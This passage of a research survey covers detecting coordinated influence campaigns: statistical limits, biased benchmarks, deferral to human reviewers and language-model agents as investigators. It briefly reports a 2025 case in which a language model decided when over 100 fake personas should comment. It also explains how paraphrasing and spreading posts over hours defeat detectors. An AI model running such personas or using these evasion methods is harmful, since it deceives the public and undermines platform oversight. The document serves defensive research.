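The formulas also rest on strong assumptions. They treat all pairs as independent, although an account that happens to be active at a busy moment can raise the scores of every pair it belongs to. They assume a single group of known size, with the same signal throughout, and a p-value for every pair. In real data, many pairs share no items and so have no p-value. Iannucci and colleagues give these pairs a score of zero, which leaves "easy" verdicts valid but makes "hard" and "impossible" ones approximate.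 The claim that no fast test can do better depends on the planted clique hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in computer science. For groups smaller than √*n*, much of the question remains open even if the conjecture is true.

The test also measures only timing. If 50 accounts share the same obscure article over three weeks, the suspicious part is their choice of article, which the test does not measure.

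### Results on 26 known operations

Iannucci and colleagues applied the theory to 26 labelled information operations and seven types of action, including reposts, replies, hashtags and links. This gave 199 cases, each combining an operation with one type of action or with all types pooled. They estimated μ from the accounts known to belong to each operation, so the table shows how detectable the operations were to someone who already knew which accounts were involved.

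| Null model | Impossible | Hard | Easy | No signal | Share easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 6 | 25 | 168 | 0 | 84% |
| Uniform-account | 10 | 26 | 162 | 1 | 81% |
| Account-activity | 51 | 24 | 107 | 17 | 54% |
| Item-virality | 14 | 13 | 72 | 100 | 36% |

Every row uses the same accounts and actions, but the share of easy cases ranges from 36% to 84% depending on how chance is defined. The 36% figure is partly a result of incomplete data. The dataset contains only a sample of ordinary users, so often just two accounts in it acted on a given post or link. If each acted once, the item-virality model has no other times to draw from and always returns a *p* of 1.

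The regimes predicted detection success quite well. Iannucci and colleagues used a spectral method to pick out the members of each operation and scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. The median F1 was between 0.35 and 0.66 in the easy cases, depending on the null model, and at most 0.04 in the hard and impossible cases.

For reposts under the uniform-account model, the new method's median F1 was 0.62. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues' earlier *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) compared 20 methods on the same operations, and the best reached 0.39. However, the new method received the number of campaign accounts in advance, and the older comparison scored each method on whichever group best matched the true one. An analyst facing an unknown campaign would have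 neither the number of accounts nor the true group to match against.

In theory, if a group coordinates equally in *M* independent ways, combining them lowers every boundary by a factor of √*M*, so four types of action would halve the signal needed from each. In practice, the average pair had something to compare in only 1.34 of the seven types, and different members of an operation did different things. More operations counted as "easy" after pooling, but all of them were already easy for at least one single type of action.

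### Why a dense group is weak evidence

When Iannucci and colleagues pooled all the action types, the spectral method returned groups with a median precision (the share of accounts that belonged to the operation) of only 0.04 to 0.22, depending on the null model. Yet these groups had 1.5 to 3.8 times the operation's signal. The method had found accounts that were more tightly synchronized than the campaign, and most of them belonged to ordinary users.

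Across the four null models, 81 cases fell in the theory's impossible regime. A search heuristic still found a significantly dense group in 77 of them, but only 19 of the 81 groups it returned contained more campaign accounts than a random selection plausibly would.

The usual significance test shuffles the weights of the ties, searches the shuffled network for dense groups and compares them with the group from the real data. Shuffling destroys every pattern in the network, including those that come from time zones, fandoms and breaking news. A group that passes the test is therefore more than random noise, but it could be an audience that follows the same news source at the same hour rather than a coordinated campaign.

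Some detectors nevertheless rely on density. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, studied posts about the 2024 US election on X, Facebook and Telegram. Their software removed weak ties and poorly connected accounts until even the least dense remaining group was markedly dense, which they considered a conservative way to avoid flagging legitimate users. This filtering protects against chance overlaps, but the 26 operations suggest that it could also flag close-knit ordinary communities more readily than loosely organized campaigns. Cinus and colleagues measured density on shared links rather than on timing, so the later results don't test their method directly. They also found that the groups systematically promoted Russian-affiliated media, which makes their case for foreign interference stronger than density alone would.

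Ordinary users discussing the same topic are the obvious comparison group, and findings made without them may not hold up. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues reported deliberate, strategic interaction among the covert campaigns of 13 states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) re-examined this using campaigns from 16 countries and control accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time.

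The researchers compared retweets, replies and five kinds of similarity, such as shared links and similar text. For retweets and replies, they scored each account by multiplying two fractions: the share of its activity that went to the other state's campaign, and the number of those interactions divided by the number of posts that campaign had published. For example, an account that makes ten retweets, two of them from a campaign with 100 posts, scores 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.004. An account that makes 1,000 retweets, two of them from the same campaign, scores a hundred times lower because a very active user is more likely to retweet a campaign's posts by chance.

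None of the 197 tests gave statistically significant evidence that states were working together. Some seemed to be in the combined totals, but control accounts interacted in much the same way. For example, the campaign from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates appeared to have a relationship with Qatar's, but the p-values for that pair were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies.

This removes the statistical support for the earlier claim but does not prove that the states never cooperated. The data included only 29 campaign accounts from Qatar and 11 from Bangladesh, so a small joint effort could easily have gone unnoticed. Pantè and colleagues also note that they had control accounts for only some of the documented operations, and that hashtags can select a broader or narrower conversation than the one a campaign took part in.

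### The campaigns missing from the benchmarks

The labels in this research come mostly from the platforms. Twitter published archives of accounts it had suspended and linked to state-backed operations, and researchers treat those accounts as the true members. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, added control accounts for 26 campaigns and included their posts on unrelated topics so that researchers could compare more of each user's behavior. This is a clear improvement on earlier collections, but the data still omit campaigns that Twitter never caught.

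Recall on such a benchmark is the share of already caught accounts that a new detector also finds. If Twitter mainly caught operators who posted in bursts, a detector that looks for bursts will look excellent. Measured precision can be too low, because a flagged control account counts as a mistake even if it belongs to an undiscovered campaign.

Iannucci and colleagues found signs of this kind of bias in their own results. The two uniform null models describe ordinary users worst, because they don't account for daily habits or viral posts, yet using them recovered the campaigns best. That would be odd if the campaign accounts had blended in with ordinary users' routines. One explanation is that Twitter failed to catch the operators who hid better, so they never entered the data. Another is that the controls included at most 100 posts per account on the campaign's dates, which made the same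 coincidence look more extreme for a campaign account than for a control.

The labels are also getting old. The Twitter data are from before the company became X in 2023, so they contain little from campaigns that use current language models.

### What language models change

Campaigns used to repeat the same text because original posts took time to write. A language model can now give every account its own wording, in several languages, at almost no cost. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how this affects detectors. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, and inserted artificial campaigns of five to 20 channels. A language model wrote both the campaign posts, which promoted fictional stories, and ordinary posts that served as cover. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew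 exactly which channels took part.

Each detector's reported AUC is the chance that it scores a random campaign channel higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector of identical text scored perfectly when the channels copied posts, but it was useless once each channel paraphrased. A detector of synchronized posting scored at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, and between 0.42 and 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. The detector of shared links failed when the campaign left out the link, and an operator can make all three changes in an afternoon.

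Comparing meaning worked much better. A multilingual model that turns each post into numbers representing its content identified every campaign in which each channel made four campaign posts a day, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It did worse on quieter campaigns. When each channel made one vague campaign post a day, an analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would have found at most one campaign channel, although the AUC was still 0.94 for paraphrased posts and 0.87 when each channel wrote in its own voice.

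The mistakes were also uneven across political groups. To catch 80% of the channels in the quiet campaign with individual voices, the detector had to flag about 17% of ordinary channels, including 30% of those devoted to alternative geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran and its allies, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small (only eight channels were Israeli). A detector based on similar wording had the opposite bias during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, when it flagged five of those eight. This is probably because channels that relay the same sources resemble each other, whatever their politics. A platform that lowers its threshold to catch quiet campaigns will flag more of these ordinary channels.

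Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation of the whole environment, in which a language model played 100 of the channels. Simulations could supply the labels that platforms lack, but every detector failed in this one. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times more similar to each other in meaning than the real ones, so campaign channels didn't stand out. Campaign channels also posted more cover material in the simulation, which explains part of the failure. Some simulated channels retold the campaign's story in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as members. Real audiences could cause the same confusion, but a simulation with such uniform channels can't show how often.

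Another approach is to look for machine-written text. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines the results of a single-message detector across users, topics and time, because a cluster of flagged messages is more informative than any one of them. The method recovered clear patterns in artificial campaigns, and it detected increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 US election. But ordinary people use language models too. Cinus and colleagues found that coordinated accounts used AI-generated text significantly more than other users on Telegram, but less on Facebook.

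Behavior may be a better clue than wording if wording is easy to vary. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) represents an account's history as a string of symbols for actions such as posting, replying and pausing. It then splits the string into sessions and measures how much each differs from the one before. Accounts in the same campaign tend to change in similar ways. On 32 campaigns, a classifier based on these changes reached an average F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for synchronized activity, 0.56 for shared hashtags and 0.53 for shared retweets.

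The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. The classifier learned from labelled accounts, which nobody has at the start of an investigation, and the test data contained as many campaign accounts as ordinary ones. Its precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.88 imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of ordinary accounts. If only one account in 100 belonged to a campaign, the classifier's precision would fall below 8%. The older methods also did better on the one network known to have used ChatGPT, a set of 1,140 bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams. These bots still amplified each other's posts, as earlier ones did, and synchronized activity and shared retweets both scored 0.99 on them, compared with 0.94 for the new method.

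Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) needed even less of an account's history in *Beyond Content*. They studied 12,064 Reddit users, 99 of whom Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, and modelled what each user tended to do next in a given situation. From only three actions, their best classifier reached an F1 of 91.4%, averaged over the two classes, compared with 74.2% for one that analyzed the text. The Russian accounts often began with several new threads in quick succession, while most newcomers reply to other people first.

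This method is useful for spotting suspicious accounts early, but it classifies them one at a time, so it can't establish that they act together. All the positive examples come from a single organization between 2015 and 2018. Schneider and colleagues tested the method's robustness by replacing some actions at random, whereas a real operator would change the habits that gave the accounts away. The clearest of those habits was that the Russian accounts rarely replied to anyone. Writing convincing replies used to take a person's time, but in the case Anthropic described in 2025, a language model was already deciding when more than 100 personas should comment on other people's posts.

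## Which flags a machine settles and which go to a person

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to campaigns. Its detector flags 90% of the campaign accounts and 0.1% of the others. That gives 4,500 correct flags and 9,995 false ones, so precision is 31%.

At ten minutes each, reviewing all 14,495 flags by hand would take about 2,400 hours, or a full work week for 60 people. Automatically removing every flagged account would take no analyst time, but it would remove more than two innocent users for each campaign account. Platforms therefore let software settle some cases and pass the others to a person, which researchers call deferral.

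### Two cut-offs

To sort the flags, a platform needs the probability *p* that an account belongs to a campaign. A detector's similarity score is not a probability, so someone first has to check how often past accounts with a given score turned out to be campaign accounts. The platform also has to put a cost on each kind of mistake. Suppose a wrongful removal costs 20, a missed campaign account costs 5 and a review costs 1, and that reviewers are always right. The expected costs are then:

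- 20(1 − *p*) for removing the account automatically
- 5*p* for leaving it alone
- 1 for sending it to a person

Automatic removal has a lower expected loss than review when 20(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 0.95. Leaving the account alone has a lower expected loss than review when 5*p* is less than 1, which means *p* is below 0.20. Accounts between the two cut-offs go to a person. A platform without reviewers would have a single cut-off at 0.80, where removing an account and leaving it alone both have an expected loss of 4.

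The average flag in the example has a *p* of 0.31, so it should go to a person. Reviewing all 14,495 accounts would cost about 14,500, compared with 22,500 for ignoring them all and about 200,000 for removing them all.

Review reduces the expected loss most at a probability of 0.80, where the reduction is 3. At 0.50 the reduction is only 1.5, because leaving the account alone would carry an expected loss of just 2.5. A platform that gives its reviewers the accounts closest to 0.50 would therefore be using their time badly.

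Real reviewers make mistakes, partly because the flag influences them. If their error rate is *e* in both directions, the expected loss from a review is 1 + *e*(20(1 − *p*) + 5*p*), and the range of cases worth reviewing narrows.

| Reviewer error rate | Leave alone below | Remove automatically above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 37.5% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

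If reviewers have an error rate of 10%, the platform should take no action on the average flag, because reviewers would wrongly remove a tenth of the innocent accounts they saw. Reviewers who require strong evidence before removing an account would make fewer of these serious mistakes, so more flags would be worth sending to them. At an error rate of 37.5%, no flag is worth sending to a reviewer.

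### When the queue is too long

In spring 2023 Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, according to Meta figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Lykouris and Weng criticize the usual practice of using cut-offs that stay the same regardless of how many reviewers are working or how many cases are waiting.

A platform can deal with a backlog by treating each review as more expensive than it is. In the example with perfect reviewers, raising the cost from 1 to 2 shrinks the band to between 0.40 and 0.90. At a cost of 3, the band runs from 0.60 to 0.85, and at 4 it disappears. Accounts near 0.80 stay in the queue longest, as they should, because reviewing them saves the most.

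Lykouris and Weng's algorithm makes a similar adjustment continuously. It weighs the estimated harm of leaving a post to the software against the delay that sending it to a person would cause to other posts, measured by the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations it did much better than rules that ignored congestion. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) proved in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that the best cut-off for a language model's answers also changes with the backlog. Accounting for the queue helped a great deal when experts fell behind, but made no difference when they could finish each case before the next arrived. Both models assume that the human reviewer is always right, so they probably send people too many cases.

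*QUEST* (2021), which describes a simulator for planning review queues, notes that reviewers differ in their languages and expertise, and that waiting for the best-matched reviewer slows the decision. On a small team of campaign analysts, a network that posts in Azerbaijani may have to wait for the one analyst who reads the language.

### Training software to pass cases on

A cut-off based on the software's confidence doesn't account for whether a person would do any better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment. Sending those cases to a doctor makes things worse if the doctor is even poorer at detecting it. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model to improve the decisions of the whole system, including the person's. They showed that the older approach, which applies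 the same penalty to every deferral, is a special case of learning to defer in which the person is equally reliable on all cases.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the ideal rule for a system in which every mistake costs the same. For a case *x*, the software should defer when

max P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ P(*M* = *Y* | *x*)

where *Y* is the true answer and *M* is the expert's answer. The left side is the chance that the software's best guess is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right. Their training method adds "defer" to the list of answers the model can give, and treats it as a correct answer for every training case that the expert got right.

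One test of this approach used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and a simulated expert who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English. The classifier alone labelled about 89.5% of tweets correctly, and the combined system 92.9%. A simpler method, which estimated the classifier's confidence and the expert's separately and compared them, reached 92.4%, so most of the gain came from having a second decision-maker.

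The simpler method also widened a gap in error rates. On its own, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. When Mozannar and Sontag paired it with an expert who was about equally accurate on both kinds of tweet, the gap for the combined system rose to 44.9 points. Adding an even-handed reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee that the combined system will treat groups equally. A platform whose detector flags some political communities more than others would have to test the software and its analysts together.

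A campaign team's main obstacle is estimating the right side of the formula, how likely an analyst is to be correct on a given case. This requires many past decisions by that analyst and an independent record of the truth. Researchers often lack such data too. The expert in the tweet experiment was simulated, and Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) estimates that even with pre-training, one learned method needed about 11,400 to 17,700 expert-labelled everyday images to reliably beat a simpler rule that used 1,500.

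Meta had exposed about 200 influence operations by 2024, which is far fewer examples than that. For most of them, the only label is the investigators' own conclusion, so an undiscovered mistake would look like a correct decision in the training data. Fraud detection is an easier setting. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) could train its alert software on three months of applications already labelled as fraudulent or legitimate.

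### Letting people choose where to trust the software

Analysts can also decide in advance which kinds of cases the software may handle. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested this with 240 crowdworkers. Participants searched a collection of comments for a keyword, looked at how a model classified the results, and added the word to a list if they trusted the model on those comments. The system then reported a comment only if it contained a listed word and the model classified it as toxic. A comparison group wrote keyword rules without a model, and those rules reported every comment containing the keyword.

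The model was trained on Wikipedia comments. On other Wikipedia comments, delegation had higher precision than the model alone or the ordinary keyword rules. On Reddit comments, where the model was much weaker, delegation still beat the model but not the keyword rules. Participants who also saw a list of the words that most influenced the model did worse than those who wrote keyword rules without its help. Many of them chose a common swear word from the list, which Reddit users often write in harmless comments.

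A campaign team could delegate in the same way, for example by letting software act on accounts that share the registration traces of a known operation. Meta already does something similar with its expert-written rules for terrorist accounts. But the Reddit result suggests that delegation helps least when the software handles unfamiliar material, which includes any new campaign. The experiment also focused on precision, so it gives little information about how many toxic comments the rules missed.

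Newer systems are built to predict when a language model will be wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model on signals such as the probabilities behind an answer, the language model's reported confidence, and whether it had marked the evidence or the policy as unclear. They set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of a mistake. For GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, accepting every answer on a set of text posts cost $127. The best rule based on a single confidence measure cost $132 because it sent so many correct answers to people. The new method cost $38 and cut reviews from 331 to 148. On videos in 12 languages, it helped some models but did no better than a single-measure rule for two open-weight models. It also needs labelled decisions for training, and its cost formula assumes that reviewers catch every error they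 see.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model may be most confident about the posts on which people disagree most, such as satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language. A confidence cut-off would then keep these posts away from reviewers. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) runs several model agents with different perspectives and compares both their conclusions and their reasons. This picked out contested posts better than measuring only the amount of disagreement, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps human reviewers decide better or faster.

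### Why a score per account suits fake accounts better than campaigns

Most of this research treats each case as separate, which is a reasonable approximation for mass-produced fake accounts. Meta disables hundreds of millions of them in a quarter, so it can check a sample of accounts at each score and adjust its cut-offs. A mistake usually affects one person, who can appeal.

The software flags the accounts in a suspected campaign based on shared evidence. Suppose it gives each of 50 accounts a *p* of 0.96 because they all posted the same links within seconds of each other. If the errors were independent, automatic removal would affect about two innocent users. But if all 50 flags depend on that one pattern, there is a 96% chance that every removal is correct and a 4% chance that every removal is a mistake. Those mistakes could silence an entire activist group.

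The cut-offs also change when a person investigates the group as a whole. With the same costs per account, wrongly removing a group of 50 accounts costs 1,000 and missing it costs 250. If the investigation costs as much as ten ordinary reviews, the cut-offs move to 0.04 and 0.99, so nearly every flagged group should go to a person. If it costs as much as 100 reviews, they are 0.40 and 0.90. If it costs as much as 200, no group is worth investigating. A quick first look at many groups, followed by a full investigation of a few, is therefore better than a single review stage.

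These cut-offs depend on accurate probabilities, and a platform sees too few campaigns to check the probabilities well. If 20 groups each had a *p* of 0.95, the expected number of false alarms would be one, but none or two would be unsurprising. New campaigns also behave differently from old ones. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier on the activity of whole groups, using ten campaigns that Twitter had caught and four ordinary communities. Precision reached 0.985 when the test covered later activity by the same groups, but with the same setup it fell to 0.60 on campaigns and communities that the classifier had not seen before.

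Campaigns made up at least a quarter of the cases in that setup, far more than on a real platform. When only about one case in ten was a campaign and the classifier had fewer campaigns to learn from, its precision was 0.28. The false alarms included members of the US Congress reacting to the State of the Union address and British MPs marking Remembrance Sunday. Vargas and colleagues concluded that coordination is a matter of degree and that an analyst should make the decision, using the classifier's output as evidence.

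### Who decides what is urgent

The weight given to missing a campaign account, 5 in the example, is a judgment about how much a campaign matters. If a platform sets it at 1 for a small country, missing an account counts as no worse than reviewing one, so no account there is worth a person's time. Software would still remove accounts with a *p* above about 0.95, but nobody would review the rest.

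As a data scientist at Facebook, Sophie Zhang found that staff of Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Honduras, were boosting his Facebook page with hundreds of thousands of fake likes. According to Time, they ran fake profiles and Pages that posed as organizations, businesses and ordinary Hondurans. Zhang told a UK parliamentary committee that Facebook took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half months to take the campaign down, according to a news report on Storyfa. She also said that the operation soon came back and that many of the accounts were still active when she left the company.

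The delay came after detection. In an interview published by Fortune (2021), Zhang said that essentially everyone agreed the activity was bad, but "people couldn't agree on whose job it was to deal with it". She had raised it with her managers, the threat intelligence team and many of the platform's integrity teams. She also said that most of Facebook's removals in small countries were reactions to reports from outside groups, which would leave countries without such groups at a disadvantage.

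Facebook disputed her account of its priorities. It told the Guardian in April 2021 that it pursued abuse around the world and had removed more than 100 networks for coordinated inauthentic behavior, about half of them domestic networks in regions that included Latin America. Those removals are evidence of wide enforcement, but they don't explain why this case waited nine months for an investigation.

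A better detector would not have shortened that wait. The platform could assign every flagged group to a named team, set a deadline for the first review, and record who lowers a case's priority and why. Comparing waiting times by country would then show whether cases from some places always wait longest.

### Checking what nobody flagged

Once a platform stops having people review a kind of case, it stops learning whether the software handles that kind correctly. Saketos and colleagues show that a few lucky early results can make the software look reliable on some type of question, so the system stops sending those questions to experts and gets no further evidence to correct the estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming a low accuracy until enough expert reviews show otherwise. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the review queue for a post whose label would improve future decisions,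 but allow only one such post at a time so that these reviews don't use up the reviewers' time.

A campaign team also has to review a random sample of the accounts the software did not flag, because that is the only way to find out how many of them belong to a campaign.

The sample has to be large. In the opening example, the detector misses 500 campaign accounts among almost 10 million unflagged ones, or about one in 20,000. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would contain none of them about 61% of the time. If the sample contained none, the detector could still have missed as many as roughly 3,000 accounts, at the 95% confidence level, so the platform could say only that recall was probably at least 60%.

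Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off makes better use of reviewers' time. Suppose 300 of the 500 missed accounts are among the 100,000 unflagged accounts with the highest scores. Reviewing a random 2,000 of these would turn up about six missed accounts, and since each reviewed account represents 50, the estimate would be about 300. The platform still needs to review a random sample of the remaining accounts, or it will never discover a type of campaign that its detector scores as ordinary.

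Reviewers should also examine accounts that share the sampled account's links, wording or registration details, because a single persona in a well-run campaign may look normal. This makes each check slower, and a team with a backlog of flags will be tempted to drop the sample checks first. Automatic removals need random checks too, since appeals come only from people who choose to complain, and some of them are campaign operators.

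## Language-model agents as investigators

A conventional detector gives the analyst a score and perhaps the network behind it. An agent built on a language model can take over more of the investigation by proposing an explanation for what a group of accounts is doing, querying the data for evidence and writing up the result. The analyst then receives a list of claims, some of which may be wrong.

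Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues built such an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and tested it on two known campaigns (*An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, 2026). FIMI, short for foreign information manipulation and interference, is the EU diplomatic service's term for state-sponsored influence campaigns.

### From a catalogue to a database query

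The agent took its ideas from DISARM, an open catalogue of techniques used in influence operations. DISARM groups techniques under broader tactics and gives each technique a number and a description. Technique T0049, for example, is "flooding the information space". DISARM adapts MITRE ATT&CK, an older catalogue that security teams use to describe cyberattacks. Investigators in different countries can use DISARM to record the same behavior under the same name.

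*Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025) lists the EU's diplomatic service and its cybersecurity agency among the official bodies that endorse DISARM. However, *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* (2025) describes DISARM as not yet ready for practical deployment, partly because its techniques are still poorly standardized.

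The agent's first round only described the data, such as the number of accounts and the period covered. In each of the next 14 rounds, the agent:

1. chose a DISARM technique, either an untried one or one that had looked promising earlier
2. wrote a hypothesis, database queries to test it and a threshold for success
3. ran the queries and graded the evidence from 0 to 10, with 7 or more counting as a pass and less than 4 as a fail
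4. split the finding into at most three separate claims.

For flooding, the agent predicted that comments would cluster in time, and it looked for hours and days when the count was more than three standard deviations from the average. Comments also cluster on election day or after breaking news, so an innocent pattern could receive a high grade. The name "flooding" also implies that somebody meant to drown out other voices, which a count of comments per hour cannot establish.

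### Testing the claims against labels

The researchers already knew which accounts belonged to each campaign, so they could check the agent's work. The Chinese data covered 774 accounts on X that had discussed Guo Wengui, a businessman and dissident. X had linked 617 of them to state-backed operations. The Russian data covered 30,297 accounts that commented on Moldovan Telegram channels before the country's September 2025 election, and the research company OpenMinds had verified 584 of them as bots.

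The system turned each claim into a condition, such as "created in August 2018", and found every account that met it. A claim passed if it included an explicit threshold, had an odds ratio of at least 3 and was statistically significant (*p* < 0.05). The odds ratio is the odds of belonging to the campaign for accounts that meet the condition, divided by the odds for accounts that don't.

| Dataset | Campaign accounts | All accounts | Claims passed | Techniques passed |
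|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign on X | 617 | 774 | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 5 of 14 |
| Russian bots on Telegram | 584 | 30,297 | 16 of 42 (38.1%) | 9 of 14 |
| Both | 1,201 | 31,071 | 24 of 84 (28.6%) | 14 of 28 |

A technique passed if at least one of its claims did. The labels show only which accounts belonged to the campaign, so the agent may have chosen the wrong technique even when it passed. For example, the accounts that fit a claim about flooding could all be bots that were doing something else.

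Even a claim that passed could be a poor guide to individual accounts. If 300 of the Telegram accounts met some condition and 17 of them were bots, the odds ratio would be about 3.1 and statistically significant. The claim would therefore pass, even though 283 of the 300 accounts were ordinary. In the Chinese data, where four in five accounts belonged to the campaign, about 92% of a small group with the same odds ratio would be campaign accounts. An analyst should therefore ask how many ordinary accounts meet a condition, as well as whether the claim passed.

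### What the experts found

Experts then reviewed the claims that had passed. The best finding in the Chinese data was a burst of new accounts in August 2018, and 97% of the accounts created that month belonged to the campaign. Researchers had already noticed the burst through manual analysis.

The precision was 97%, compared with the 80% an analyst would get by flagging every account in this dataset. Precision would be far lower on a platform where campaign accounts are rare.

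The Telegram result was more useful because the agent's patterns led to more than 30 accounts that behaved like bots and that people had missed in the original investigation. If the system still counted any of these accounts as ordinary when it tested the claims, the pass rate understates how well the agent did.

The agent also missed patterns that the experts knew about. In the Chinese data, it missed pairs of accounts that repeatedly retweeted the same posts within minutes of each other over several days, which is what conventional coordination detectors look for. On Telegram, it overlooked long runs of consecutive active days and repeated links to the same AI-generated videos. It did notice that bots wrote shorter comments, duplicated them more and received fewer reactions, but these signals were too weak to identify a bot on their own; for example, ordinary people also post the same emoji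 repeatedly.

Tseng and colleagues describe their system's output as a research aid because the system had no rule for combining the signals into a decision about an account. Behavior alone also could not separate two bot farms working at the same time, or distinguish bots from people who had been organized to post.

A run of 15 rounds took about 35 minutes and cost $11.40. That appears to cover one dataset, in which case each of the 42 claims cost about 27 cents. At 20 minutes per claim, an analyst would need 14 hours to check them all. Most of the expense is now in the checking, and based on these results, fewer than a third of the claims would pass.

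A live investigation has no labels, so the analyst would start with only the agent's own grades. Tseng and colleagues do not report how often those grades agreed with the labels. Models released since Opus 4.5 that are stronger would probably produce a larger share of good claims, but the analyst would still have no labels. The analyst can still collect control accounts and count how many meet the same condition. If a third of ordinary commenters do, the claim is worth little, even if the agent graded it highly.

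### Language models on separate parts of the job

Other researchers have tested language models on single tasks within an investigation. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model could identify the accounts in five state campaigns without labelled examples. On its own, the model had an average precision of 0.35 and recall of 0.58. On a Chinese campaign that made up less than 2% of the accounts, its precision was 0.12, so about seven in every eight flags were wrong.

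Their combined system did much better, with a precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.67. It uses a second model that learns how accounts usually space their posts, then adjusts that model's score according to the language model's verdict. The researchers compared the parts by averaging precision over all possible cut-offs. Random scores gave 0.23, the language model's verdict alone 0.29, the timing model alone 0.65 and the combination 0.72. The language model's verdict was nearly useless alone, but it added something the timing model had missed. The researchers used labels to set the final cut-off, so an analyst without labels would probably get somewhat worse results. Still, the obvious remedy for the agent's weakness on timing is to give it a conventional detector as a tool.

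Investigators also use language models to describe what a network posts. Giglietto, Marino and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated sharing behaviour detection and disinformation campaign modelling methods*, used GPT-4 to label 207 coordinated Facebook communities containing 14,832 accounts. They report that 62% of the accounts were in political networks, a figure that depends on GPT-4's labels.

*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of labelling with human coding. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sorted posts from 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X into nine categories, and two people independently coded 250 of the texts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 between the two people and 0.42 between the model and the labels the people agreed on.

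The model's accuracy varied widely between labels. People confirmed all 16 of the texts it had labelled sexual solicitation, but only 14 of the 45 it had labelled illegal material. Most of the other 31 were adult pornography. These mistakes had little effect on the main finding, that almost none of the posts were political. Using the human labels would have changed the political share from 0.038% to 0.035%. To reduce guesswork, Ichikawa and colleagues had already rewritten any definition that referred to an author's intent, so that the model judged only what was visible in the text.

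In other studies, the choice of model can reverse the conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) revisits research on whether Russian state television credits officials for good economic news and blames outside forces for bad news. Leading models' labels differed from the original human labels and from each other, enough to support opposite conclusions. Running a second model on the same posts is an easy way to discover such a problem, though two models can also make the same mistake.

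### Naming techniques and culprits

Technique labels are hard to assign even from a finished report. In *TTPrint*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the ATT&CK catalogue and found that existing methods struggle to identify most of the techniques in a report without adding unsupported ones. Some of these methods use a language model to propose and validate techniques together. Tseng and colleagues' agent also graded its own findings, so a separate model or a person should probably do the grading.

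Most published results on attribution concern easier problems than finding out who runs a campaign. In *X-Troll*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could assign accounts to one of three known campaigns. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.40 without examples and 0.49 with five, while a much smaller model with training in propaganda and evaluative language scored 0.55 and 0.62 respectively. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. The task also assumes that the right answer is on the list, but an investigator may be facing a new operator.

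*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines French articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, and concludes that models from the Llama 3 family most likely wrote them. Such a finding could help connect two sets of articles, but it doesn't identify the people who ran the model, because anyone can download Llama.

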